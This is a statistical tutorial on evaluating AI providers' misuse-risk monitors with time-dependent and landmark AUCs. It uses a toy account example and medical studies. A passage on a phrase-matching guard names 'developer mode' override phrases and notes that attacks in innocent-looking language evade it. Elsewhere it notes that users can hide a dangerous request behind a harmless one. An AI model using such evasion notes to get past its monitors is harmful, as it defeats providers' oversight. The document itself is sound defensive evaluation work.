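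## Three ways to define cases and controls at a given time

Account C is a control on day 20 and a case by day 25, so a time-dependent AUC needs a rule for classifying accounts as cases or controls at each time *t*.

The usual terms for these rules come from *Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves* (Heagerty and Zheng, 2005). Cases are cumulative if they had the event at any time up to *t*, and incident if they had it at *t*. Controls are dynamic if they are event-free through *t*, so the group shrinks as *t* advances. They are static if they are event-free through a fixed late time τ, so the group does not change with *t*.

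Researchers mostly use three combinations of case and control definitions: cumulative/dynamic, incident/dynamic and incident/static. In their lecture notes, *Introduction to Development and Evaluation of Dynamic Predictions*, Bansal and Heagerty trace them to papers from 2000, 2005 and 2004 respectively.

### The definitions, worked on the day 0 scores

In the formulas, *M* is an account's score on day 0, *T* is its misuse time as before, and *c* is the threshold for flagging an account. In each AUC, *i* is a random case and *j* is a random control. The day 0 scores are B 60, D 50, E 40, H 35, A 30, G 25, C 20 and F 10.

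A cumulative/dynamic AUC compares accounts that misused the model by time *t* with accounts that had not:

- Sensitivity: P(*M* > *c* | *T* ≤ *t*)
- Specificity: P(*M* ≤ *c* | *T* > *t*)
- AUC: P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *Tᵢ* ≤ *t*, *Tⱼ* > *t*)

At day 20 the cases are A and B, and the controls are C, D, F and G. C is still a control because its misuse doesn't happen until day 25. E and H closed before day 20, so their status is unknown and the calculation leaves them out. B outscores all four controls and A outscores all but D, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

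An incident/dynamic AUC keeps the same controls but counts only the misuse that happens at *t*, which in account logs means on that day:

- Sensitivity: P(*M* > *c* | *T* = *t*)
- Specificity: P(*M* ≤ *c* | *T* > *t*)
- AUC: P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *Tᵢ* = *t*, *Tⱼ* > *t*)

On day 15 the only case is A. B is neither a case nor a control, because its event was on day 6. The controls are C, D, F, G and H. H is still a control because its user did not close the account until day 18. A outscores C, F and G but not D or H, so the AUC is 3/5, or 0.60.

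An incident/static AUC has the same cases, but its controls must stay event-free past τ:

- Sensitivity: P(*M* > *c* | *T* = *t*)
- Specificity: P(*M* ≤ *c* | *T* > τ)
- AUC: P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *Tᵢ* = *t*, *Tⱼ* > τ)

When τ is day 25, the only controls are D, F and G. C is not a control because it misused the model on day 25, and H is not one because it closed too early for anyone to know whether it would have done so by then. A outscores two of the three controls, F and G, so the AUC on day 15 is 2/3, or 0.67.

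All three calculations leave out accounts whose status is unknown. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, call this the naïve estimator and warn that it is often biased. The AUC of 0.875 is too high because it leaves out E and H. Each would either have misused the model by day 20 or not, and in all four combinations the AUC is between 0.73 and 0.81. Both accounts score higher than A, which is a case, and lower than D, which is a control, so each would add a wrongly ranked pair whether it was a case or a control. The bias can also go the other way. In liver-disease data that Kamarudin and colleagues analysed, the naïve cumulative/dynamic AUC at one year was 0.85, and weighting the patients to make up for those lost to follow-up raised it to 0.92.

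### Why one score gives three values

The three worked figures differ partly because they are for different days. Here are the figures for all three definitions on the same days, still using only the day 0 scores.

| Day | Cumulative/dynamic | Incident/dynamic | Incident/static (τ = day 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 15 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
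| 20 | 7/8 = 0.875 | No event | No event |
| 25 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

On day 15, the cumulative/dynamic figure is the highest because it still includes B, which misused the model nine days earlier and outscores every control. Without B, the only case is A, which outscores three of the five controls, so the figure is 3/5. Switching to static controls then removes C, which A outscored, and H, which outscored A, so the figure becomes 2/3. All three figures use the same score and are correct, but they measure different things.

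The rise in the cumulative/dynamic column from 0.80 to 0.875 is spurious. No account misused the model between day 15 and day 20. The value rose because H's user closed the account, which removed from the comparison a control that had scored higher than case A.

The definitions also give different results in real data, and the differences grow over time. Kamarudin and colleagues gave each liver patient in a Mayo Clinic trial a single risk score based on five measurements taken at the start. The event was death.

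| Definition | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative/dynamic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Incident/dynamic | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Incident/static | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Some of this is due to the estimation methods, since a different incident/dynamic method gave 0.89, 0.76 and 0.72, but the overall pattern is clear enough. A ten-year-old measurement had become much worse at picking out the patients who were about to die, though someone who saw only the first row would conclude that it was still nearly as good as a new one.

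### Predicting misuse within a fixed period

The cumulative/dynamic definition is the right one when a provider makes a single decision with a fixed horizon. For example, a provider deciding on day 0 which accounts to monitor more closely for the next 30 days wants to know who will misuse the model in that time. Whether the misuse comes on day 6 or day 25 makes little difference, because the extra monitoring would cover both.

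The cumulative/dynamic definition is the most popular. Among 308 clinical papers that applied ROC methods, Kamarudin and colleagues found 69 that used it, 14 that used incident/dynamic and none that used incident/static. *Likelihood-based Modeling of Covariate-Specific Time-Dependent ROC Curves* (2025) used the cumulative/dynamic definition for a typical reason, which was to measure the accuracy of biomarkers for ALS, a nerve disease, at specific times.

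Its main weakness is that it mixes early and late events, as Blanche, Latouche and Viallon (2012) point out in *Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data*. The 0.67 at day 25 averages B's 3/3, A's 2/3 and C's 1/3 against the same three controls. If B and C swapped misuse dates, it would still be 0.67, although the monitor would then have missed the first misuser and caught the last. Each later figure also includes all the earlier cases, so the curve is slow to show that a score has gone stale.

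Starting the count later helps. A cumulative/dynamic AUC can cover a window from *s* to *t*, using only accounts that are still at risk at *s*:

AUC(*s*, *t*) = P(*Mᵢ* > *Mⱼ* | *s* < *Tᵢ* ≤ *t*, *Tⱼ* > *t*).

From day 20 to day 25, the only case is C and the controls are D, F and G. The day 0 scores discriminate poorly by then, with an AUC of 1/3.

### Choosing whom to review today

The incident/dynamic definition suits a decision that the provider makes repeatedly. A reviewer with time for three accounts today has to pick from those open today, and it doesn't matter that the monitor was right about B last week. The definition also gives a separate value for each time, so an evaluator can track performance over time or average the values into a concordance index.

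Very few accounts have their event at any given moment, so the 0.60 on day 15 depends entirely on A. One remedy is to calculate the share of at-risk controls that each case outscores, then average these shares over nearby event times. B's share is 7/7, A's is 3/5 and C's is 1/3. Only A and C have events within six days of day 20, and their average is 0.47, about the same as guessing, whereas the cumulative/dynamic AUC at day 20 was 0.875.

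Heagerty and Zheng's own method instead uses a Cox model, in which the hazard is proportional to exp(γ*M*) for some constant γ. To estimate sensitivity at time *t*, it gives each at-risk account a weight proportional to exp(γ*M*) and adds up the weights of accounts that score above the threshold. The estimate uses every at-risk account, including the many with no event that day. But it depends on the model being correct, and one account with an extreme score can get most of the weight even if it never has an event. *Comparing estimators of discriminative performance of time-to-event models* (2024) gives an example in which a single outlier led an incident/dynamic estimate to overstate how well a Cox model did on new data.

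The incident/dynamic definition also depends on exact event dates. In the scheduled-visit simulations by Rueten-Budde and colleagues, estimates from different models varied much more under this definition than under the cumulative/dynamic definition with a five-year window.

The incident/dynamic AUC can also change simply because the control group changes. Suppose C had scored 30 on day 0, the same as A. The AUC would be 0.50 on day 15 and 0.67 on day 25, although the case has a score of 30 both times. The monitor would seem to have improved, but only because C and H had left the control group. With static controls, the AUC would be 0.67 on both days.

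Over a long follow-up, changes in who is at risk more often push the AUC down. Bansal and Heagerty's lecture notes include a simulation in which the score has a fixed correlation of −0.7 with the logarithm of the event time. The true incident/dynamic AUC falls from 0.88 at the earliest time shown to 0.60 at the latest, because high scorers tend to have their events early and are then no longer at risk, and those who remain have rather similar scores. For a reviewer choosing among today's accounts, such a decline means that the score separates them less well. The decline by itself doesn't show that the monitor is faulty or that users have learned to evade it.

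### Comparing misusers with long-term harmless accounts

Static controls avoid this problem. The controls are the same accounts throughout, so any change in the incident/static AUC over time must come from the cases. This makes the definition useful for studying how misusers' scores differ from those of accounts that stay harmless for a long time, and how early the difference appears.

Static controls have another advantage that is important for misuse, which is that they exclude accounts that are about to misuse the model. Dynamic controls include them. If C had scored 55 on day 0, the pair of A and C would count as an error on day 15 under dynamic controls, even though C's score would have been a correct warning. Blanche and colleagues make the equivalent point about patients who already have a disease but no symptoms yet.

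The definition depends on choosing τ well because, as Cai, Pepe and colleagues note in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Markers for Event Times* (2003), it implicitly treats everyone who is event-free at τ as an adequate control. In breast cancer screening, according to Kamarudin and colleagues, researchers typically use two years, assuming that a cancer present at the screening would have become apparent by then. Nobody has established a comparable period for AI accounts, and an attacker could wait out any period the evaluator picks.

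The bigger objection is that no provider can act on this comparison, because on day 15 a reviewer doesn't know which accounts will be harmless past day 25 and can't set aside those that will turn out to be ambiguous. The specificity describes only accounts that stayed open and harmless, and the false-positive rate among all accounts open that day could be quite different. The 12-observation filter in SAFE's test data had a similar flaw. Static controls also exclude everyone who leaves before τ, including the many honest users who sign up for a single project.

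### The multiple myeloma comparison

Bansal and Heagerty (2019), in *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods*, studied how much the choice between cumulative and incident cases matters in practice. They used data on 775 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from a randomised trial of two treatments. Median follow-up was 8.2 years and median survival was 4.0 years. The trial had recorded eight markers once, at the start, including age, platelet count and the blood level of the protein beta-2-microglobulin. Bansal and Heagerty treated each marker as a risk score for death.

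They evaluated the markers at yearly landmark times from 0 to 6 years. At each one, they kept only the patients who were still alive and calculated a cumulative/dynamic AUC for deaths over the following year. They compared this with the incident/dynamic AUC at the same landmark time, smoothed over deaths at nearby times. The table gives both AUCs for four of the markers, with the cumulative/dynamic AUC first.

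| Marker | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-2-microglobulin | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.53 |
| Platelet count | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| Age | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.49, 0.57 |
| Calcium | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.50 |

Bansal and Heagerty's conclusion that the two AUCs agreed very closely holds at year 1, when they were within 0.03 of each other for all eight markers, and roughly holds at year 3. By year 5 the gap had reached 0.11 for calcium, which ranked first of the eight markers on one measure and sixth on the other. This gap may be mostly noise, since more than half of the patients had died by then and the 95% confidence interval for calcium's cumulative/dynamic AUC ran from 0.51 to 0.71. Still, someone choosing a marker for use at year 5 would have chosen differently depending on the definition.

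They also calculated hazard ratios, which are more familiar in medicine. Here a hazard ratio is the factor by which the hazard of death rises when a marker increases by one standard deviation. A landmark hazard ratio is an average over the whole period from the landmark to the end of the study, which flattened the trends. For beta-2-microglobulin and three other markers, the hazard ratios at a single time fell from between 1.38 and 1.56 at year 1 to between 0.97 and 1.21 at year 5. The landmark hazard ratios for the same markers started at only 1.14 to 1.25, because the year 1 average already included the later years, when the markers had stopped predicting death. They fell to between 0.92 and 1.11 by year 5. Platelet count was most informative around year 3, but its landmark hazard ratio declined steadily, from 1.28 at year 1 to 1.16 at year 3 and 1.02 at year 5.

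Hazard ratios can also make a weak score look strong. The four markers with the highest hazard ratios at year 1, all around 1.5, had incident/dynamic AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.62. A provider could report a 50% higher hazard of misuse for each standard deviation increase in its risk score, even if the score ranks accounts only a little better than chance.

The AUCs agreed less closely in a smaller dataset. Bansal and Heagerty (2017), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the time-dependent sensitivity and specificity*, analysed 312 patients from the Mayo liver trial. For a risk score that combined four baseline measurements, the incident/dynamic AUC fell from 0.84 at year 1 to 0.69 at year 4 and 0.64 at year 6. The cumulative/dynamic AUC over the year after each of those times was 0.77, 0.72 and 0.77. Only 125 patients died during the study, and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs at year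 6 overlap.

### Which definition to use for a misuse monitor

The distinction between cumulative and incident cases is less sharp than the formulas suggest, and the length of the window matters more than which definition is used. A cumulative/dynamic AUC over a short window that starts today is close to an incident/dynamic AUC for today, but the two separate as the window gets longer. Bansal and Heagerty illustrate both definitions with the same decision, choosing who receives an organ transplant. Their 2017 paper describes choosing the patients most likely to die within 90 days, six months or a year, and their 2019 paper describes choosing repeatedly among those still waiting.

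For most providers, the best main measure is probably a cumulative/dynamic AUC over successive windows, each about as long as the provider's action is meant to last. A week would suit a review queue, and a month would suit extra monitoring. This measure tolerates inexact misuse dates, and it measures something that the staff who act on the scores want to know. A smoothed incident/dynamic curve is also useful for spotting when performance changes, provided the evaluator checks whether the mix of open accounts changed at the same time. The incident/static measure is better suited to research into warning signs.

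Longer windows, however, delay evaluation. An evaluator with 90 days of logs and a 30-day window can assess scores only from the first 60 days, because the windows for later scores have not ended. If the provider retrained its monitor on day 70, the evaluator could not compute the cumulative/dynamic AUC for the new version until day 100.

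## Measuring a score each time it is updated

A provider acts on an account's current score, but most of the AUCs so far have tested the score from day 0. To test current scores, an evaluator chooses a landmark time *s* and takes the accounts that are still at risk then. The landmark AUC is the probability that an account with a misuse event in the next *w* days has a higher score at *s* than an account that is still event-free when those *w* days are over:

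AUC(*s*, *w*) = P(*Mᵢ*(*s*) > *Mⱼ*(*s*) | *s* < *Tᵢ* ≤ *s* + *w*, *Tⱼ* > *s* + *w*).

Here *M*(*s*) is an account's latest score at time *s*, and *w* is the length of the prediction window. This is the cumulative/dynamic AUC over a window, with current scores in place of the day 0 scores. Hashemi, Baghfalaki and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic prediction of an event using multiple longitudinal markers*, define it the same way for patients, except that they rank them by predicted probability of the event.

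### Calculating the landmark AUC

1. Choose the landmark times and window lengths before looking at the outcomes.
2. At each landmark time, freeze the scores, taking the latest one that each account has.
3. Keep only the accounts that are at risk.
4. Count the accounts that have a misuse event in the window as cases, and those still event-free at the end of it as controls.
5. Calculate the AUC from the case–control pairs.
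6. Repeat for the other landmark times and windows, and plot the AUC against *s* with one line for each *w*.

To freeze the scores at time *s* when testing a new monitor on old logs, a provider must give the monitor only the messages sent by *s* and none of the reviewers' later decisions. If a user has been idle, the latest score may be a week old, but it is still the right one to use because it is the score the provider would have had at *s*.

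For the eight accounts, the landmark time is day 10 and the window lasts 15 days, to day 25. B has already misused the model, so seven accounts are at risk. A and C are the cases, and D, F and G are the controls. E and H close during the window, so the calculation leaves them out for now. Day 10 scores are in brackets.

| | D (40) | F (15) | G (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
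| C (35) | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. For the same accounts and window, but with the day 0 scores, A's 30 is higher than the scores of F and G, and C's 20 is higher only than F's. If the provider had never updated its scores, the AUC on day 10 would therefore have been 3/6, or 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis*, also counted only pairs whose outcome they knew. Hashemi and colleagues instead give more weight to some of the remaining subjects to make up for those who left, as explained in a later section. Only two accounts are missing here, so we can try every possible outcome for them.

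| If observation had continued to day 25 | AUC, day 10 scores | AUC, day 0 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither E nor H misuses the model | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Only E does | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Only H does | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Both do | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The AUC is quite uncertain, but in every row it is at least 0.25 higher for the day 10 scores than for the day 0 scores. Comparisons between two scores on the same accounts are often more robust than either AUC alone.

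### How much updating adds

The gain of 0.33 is due to updating, because the accounts, outcomes and window are the same in both calculations. Comparing different landmark times does not isolate updating. The landmark AUCs for three window lengths are below. Each uses the scores from the landmark day and leaves out accounts of unknown status.

| Landmark time | 5-day window | 10-day window | 15-day window |
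|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | No event | 7/7 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Day 10 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Day 20 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Ends after day 30 |

The AUC in the last column rises by only 0.03 from day 0 to day 10, which understates the improvement from ten days of activity. The day 0 figure includes B, an easy case whose score was higher than every other account's. B was gone by day 10, so the monitor had a harder set of accounts to rank.

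An update can also fail to improve discrimination. For the ten days after day 20, the AUC is 1/3 with the day 0 scores and 2/3 with either the day 10 or the day 20 scores. The day 20 update correctly moved C above D, but it also wrongly moved G above C.

The best evidence that updating a score improves predictions of human behaviour comes from parole. *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) followed 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand, whose case managers scored their risk factors 68,667 times, about 20 times per person. Reassessments improved the prediction of reoffending over the initial scores alone, and the most recent score fitted the outcomes better than the average of the earlier ones. *Change in the Likelihood of Violent Recidivism*, which examined a different risk instrument, reports that for most risk factors both the initial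 score and the change since then predicted violent reoffending.

This is encouraging for misuse monitors, but it is little guide to how large a gain to expect. Lloyd and colleagues measured improvement in the fit of a statistical model, which doesn't translate directly into an AUC. A case manager who meets someone regularly also learns things that a monitor reading messages can't, such as a lost job or a new circle of friends.

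### Why later landmark times are not directly comparable

By day 20 only C, D, F and G are still at risk. The AUC for a ten-day window falls from 1.00 on day 10 to 0.67 on day 20, but this doesn't mean the monitor got worse. As with the incident/dynamic AUC, high scorers tend to have their events early, so the AUC at each landmark time is based on a different set of accounts still at risk.

A simple approach is to plot the discrimination of the current score and the day 0 score at each landmark time, using the same accounts for both. Both lines may fall as the population changes, but the gap between them still measures what updating adds for the accounts open at that time. The plot should also give the number of cases at each point, which is only one on day 20.

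The same event can count at neighbouring landmark times if their windows overlap. For example, an account's misuse on day 15 counts in the 15-day windows from both day 0 and day 10, so the two AUCs aren't independent. To estimate the uncertainty in the AUCs, the evaluator should resample whole accounts, with all their scores, and recompute every AUC from the same resample.

### Landmark models and joint models

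"Landmarking" can also mean building a new prediction model, whereas the method described so far evaluates an existing score without fitting a model. To build a landmark model, the analyst fits a Cox regression to the accounts at risk at *s*, with each account's latest score as an input, and estimates the probability that the event will happen in the window. If the score is the only input and predicted risk rises with it, the model ranks the accounts in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. The ranking can improve only if the model uses more information, such as how fast the score has been rising.

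The main alternative is a joint model, which estimates two things together: how each subject's score develops over time, and how the hazard depends on it. In the basic version that Rizopoulos and colleagues describe, an observed score is an underlying value *m*(*t*) plus random error, and the hazard is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(α *m*(*t*)).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that all subjects share, and α measures how strongly the underlying value affects the risk.

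Suppose a patient's last test was in year 3 and a doctor wants a prediction in year 5. The usual landmark model treats the year 3 result as current. A joint model extrapolates the patient's trajectory to year 5 from the patient's own results and the typical course in other patients. According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, a landmark model also assumes that the timing of measurements is unrelated to the marker and to the event, and that censoring is unrelated to past marker values. A joint model allows both measurement timing and censoring to depend on values already observed. This is attractive for an AI provider, which examines accounts with high scores more closely and removes some of them. But these advantages hold only if the joint model is roughly correct.

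Rizopoulos and colleagues compared joint models with landmark models on 285 patients with a transplanted heart valve. They used both to predict death or reoperation within the next two years among the 207 patients still at risk after 7.5 years. The joint models had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.61, and the landmark models 0.53 to 0.57. None of these is impressive. The joint model with the smallest prediction error also had the lowest AUC of the four joint models. In simulations, the joint models predicted more accurately than the landmark models in three of four scenarios and about equally well in the other. But the simulated data came from joint models, which gave those models an advantage.

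Landmarking and joint models can give quite different results in real data. In *Landmarking 2.0* (2021), Putter and van Houwelingen proposed a compromise between them. They first fit a simple model of how the marker changes over time. For each patient, this model predicts the marker's value on every later day of the window, given the patient's measurements up to the landmark time and survival to that day. They then use the predicted values in a Cox model. This avoids most of the computation that a joint model requires.

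They tested it on 488 patients with liver cirrhosis, using a blood-clotting index measured up to year 3 to predict death in the following two years. The table gives the reduction in squared prediction error compared with a model with no inputs.

| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Joint model | 2.1% |
| Landmark model, last observed value | 5.8% |
| Landmark model, smoothed value at year 3 | 8.0% |
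| Landmarking 2.0 | 8.0% |
| Landmarking 2.0, marker modelled backwards from death | 8.7% |

The joint model did worst. Most of the improvement over the last observed value came from smoothing noise in the marker. Predicting the marker's future course made no further difference until Putter and van Houwelingen modelled it backwards from death. They advise caution with the backward model, partly because the marker fell sharply only about two months before death, and such a fall is hard to foresee two years ahead. They also stress that these results come from just one application.

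*Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-Event Data* (Velasco-Pardo, Lees and colleagues, 2026) studies populations with hidden groups whose markers follow different paths. This seems a reasonable description of AI accounts, where a student, a business and an attacker may all have the same score today for different reasons. The method estimates which group each subject belongs to and adds the group label to a landmark model. In simulations with three hidden groups, the label accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and without it the method was no better than ordinary smoothing. Joint models with hidden groups usually ranked subjects about as well, but they took longer to fit and their predicted probabilities were much less accurate.

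On data from 467 patients with HIV, whose doctors had repeatedly counted their CD4 immune cells, the best method depended on the landmark time and the window. These are some of the AUCs for predicting death:

| Method | Month 8, next 3 months | Month 12, next 3 months | Month 12, next 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CD4 counts | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Last CD4 count | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Smoothed CD4 count | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
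| Two hidden groups, with label | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Joint model, three hidden groups | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Most of these differences are well within the confidence intervals, and Velasco-Pardo and colleagues conclude that no single model was best throughout. But the joint models' probabilities were poor. At month 8, their squared error over three months was 0.17 to 0.19, compared with 0.10 for a model that ignored CD4 counts. The model in the first row used only which drug each patient was taking, so the improvement in the second row shows the value of having CD4 counts at all, rather than of updating them. Measuring the gain from updating would require a row for a model that used each patient's first CD4 count.

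A joint model makes most sense when measurements are noisy and infrequent and the marker changes smoothly. Misuse scores are often the opposite. A monitor may compute a score after every message, and the score can jump when a user who has been fixing spreadsheets asks for help with ransomware, much as C's score jumps from 35 to 80. Velasco-Pardo and colleagues add that joint models need a common starting point for everyone, which is awkward when accounts enter observation at different ages. A landmark model is therefore the better first choice for a provider that wants to build a new predictor. The provider should test the predictor on accounts that weren't used to fit it. A provider needs neither model if it only wants to know how good its existing score is.

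### When a busy account looks like a dangerous one

Many monitors score single messages and then combine the results into one score for the account, and the way they combine them can make a useless monitor look excellent.

Suppose message scores are pure noise and the monitor gives each account the highest score of any of its messages. By the landmark time, each misusing account has *m* scored messages and each harmless account has *n*. If we pool the messages of one misusing and one harmless account, each of the *m* + *n* messages is equally likely to have the top score. The misusing account therefore has the higher score with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is the AUC. With 50 messages against 5, the AUC is 50/55, or 0.91.

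Other ways of combining scores have the same problem to different degrees. The table gives the AUC that noise alone produces when comparing accounts with 50 messages to accounts with 5. In the middle column, message scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the last column, 98% of messages score 0 and a random 2% score 100, which is closer to how a message classifier behaves.

| Account score | Evenly spread noise | Rare false alarms |
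|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Maximum | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The sum has the worst bias, because 50 messages add up to about 2,500 points and 5 messages can't exceed 500. Averaging is also biased when false alarms are rare, even though it looks safe in the middle column. About 90% of accounts with 5 messages then have no false alarm, so their average is exactly 0, while 64% of accounts with 50 messages have at least one. The latest score doesn't have this bias, but a user can hide a dangerous request by following it with a harmless one.

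The bias can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In the example, B has one score before its misuse and G has three over the full 30 days. If the scores were noise, B would have the higher maximum only one time in four.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in intensive care. Do and colleagues tested a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every hour. One evaluation used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, or over the whole stay for patients who never developed it. The patients without sepsis generally had longer records and so more chances of a high score. Do and colleagues corrected this by pairing each of these patients with a random sepsis patient and cutting the record at the same number of hours after admission.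 This raised the AUC by 0.04 in American data and by 0.08 in 40,132 admissions in Berlin.

Cutting the records had the opposite effect on two other evaluations in the American data. Matching lowered the AUC by 0.14 when Do and colleagues used a single score from six hours before onset or the end of the record, and by 0.06 when they used every hourly score. They attribute this to uncut records including the hours before discharge, when patients are doing well and are easy to recognise as low-risk. They prefer to use every hourly score without matching, because a hospital monitors patients until they leave. This is reasonable for measuring the overall alarm system, but it lets scores from late in a harmless stay raise the AUC. A landmark AUC avoids the problem by comparing everyone at the same time, though it doesn't remove differences in how many messages accounts send per day.

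### The peak-plus-accumulation formula

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives an unusually complete formula for combining message scores. The formula is meant for software that sits between users and a model and has to block attacks without calling another model. The software checks each message for several categories of suspicious phrases, such as ones telling the model it is now in developer mode, and gives the message a score from 0 to 1.

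Corll begins with the weakness of averages. An average can't exceed the highest message score, so a user who sends twenty messages that each score 0.5 still averages 0.5 and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. The proposed score for a conversation is instead

score = peak + 0.45 × *r* + 0.15 × (*k* − 1) + bonuses,

where the peak is the highest message score, *r* is the share of messages that match any category, and *k* is the number of different categories matched. If nothing matches, the category term is zero. There is a bonus of 0.2 for scores that keep rising and of 0.7 for a user who keeps resending nearly the same message. The total can't exceed 1. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the software blocks the request.

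Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It flagged 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. The harmless conversations were nearly all real, but Corll composed the attacks, mostly from sentences in four of the categories that the formula looks for. The recall therefore mainly measures how well the formula adds up matches when there are any. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocent-looking language. Corll considers such attacks out of scope for phrase matching.

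The result is also sensitive to where the threshold falls. When Corll raised the weight on *r* from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a conversation in which every message scored 0.3 now reached exactly 0.7. An AUC covers all thresholds, so it would probably have changed much less.

These figures are for conversations, and the formula would behave differently on the full history of an account. The share *r* doesn't grow with volume, but the peak and the number of categories can rise but never fall as messages accumulate. With the default weights, matching any three of the four phrase categories is enough to reach 0.7, however many harmless messages surround the matches. If each harmless message had a 0.5% chance of matching each category by accident, independently of the others, an account with 5 messages would almost never match three categories, but about 4% of accounts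 with 50 messages would, and 96% of those with 500. Real accidental matches cluster in certain users, such as people who write fiction, so the true figures would be lower. A provider should still limit a formula like this to a recent period or a fixed number of messages before applying it to accounts.

### Separating skill from volume

An easy check is to use the number of messages as the risk score and calculate its landmark AUC. If the message count alone reaches 0.85, a monitor with 0.88 adds little. Another check is to shuffle the message scores randomly among all messages, so that each account keeps its number of messages but gets scores drawn from all accounts. The AUC after shuffling measures how well the combining rule separates accounts by message volume alone.

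If volume is a problem, the evaluator can set landmark times by message count instead of by day. At the 50th message every account has 50 scores, so a monitor that produces only noise gets an AUC of 0.50 whether it uses the maximum, the sum or the average. But accounts that never reach 50 messages drop out, including those that misuse the model before then. Using several landmark times, such as the 5th, 20th and 50th messages, limits this loss.

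The evaluator can also measure time in days and compare each case only with controls that had sent a similar number of messages by the landmark time. This keeps the windows useful for planning reviews, but the busiest cases may have few controls.

Neither correction is always right, because volume can be real evidence of misuse. Someone using a model to attack thousands of websites has to send many requests, so a monitor's measured performance should partly reflect its ability to detect this. It makes sense to report the AUC both with and without matching. The unmatched AUC measures how well the score ranks the provider's actual accounts, and the matched AUC measures how well the monitor distinguishes accounts by the content of their messages.

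### Scores that reflect someone else's suspicion

A score can also appear to predict well because someone had already spotted the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use. The model updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes from the electronic health record. Its inputs include antibiotics, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them can raise the score.

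Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took the highest score in each stay and calculated the AUC with three cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
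| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before the first relevant test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% |

Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model didn't help to identify sepsis before clinicians had recognised it. They also considered whether the last AUC was low because less information is available early in a stay. The AUC of a simpler model that didn't use doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the Epic model's decline would therefore have happened even if it hadn't used those orders, so the extra 0.06 is better evidence that it depended on doctors than the whole 0.15.

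Using maximum scores probably exaggerates the contrast too. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, against 86 for the others, but they met the sepsis criteria after a median of only 5 hours. If a model produced independent random scores at regular intervals, comparing maximum scores over 268 and 86 hours would give an AUC of about 0.76, and comparing them over 5 and 86 hours would give about 0.05. Real scores change slowly from one update to the next, so the actual effect must be far smaller, but it would still raise the first AUC and lower the other two, and may partly explain why the last one is below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues did compare sepsis patients with similar amounts of data, but they used all the patients without sepsis as controls each time. Cutting the controls' records at matching times, as Do and colleagues did, would have given a cleaner test.

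Even with this reservation, the study is a serious warning for misuse monitors. An account may come under suspicion because another user reports it, investigators link it to a banned account, or the police contact the provider. If the monitor uses any of this as an input, or if the provider starts collecting more data on the account, the next score will partly reflect what people already know.

Suppose another user reports A on day 8 and a reviewer opens a case. The monitor counts an open case as a warning sign, so it raises A's score to 70 on day 10. Without the case, A's score would have stayed at 30, below D's, and the AUC from day 10 to day 25 would have been 4/6 instead of 5/6.

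To prevent this, the provider should record when a person first had reason to suspect each account, and the evaluator should leave that account out of all later landmark times. In this example, that removes A from the day 10 comparison, so C is the only case and the AUC is 2/3. A still counts on day 0, with the score it had before anyone was suspicious.

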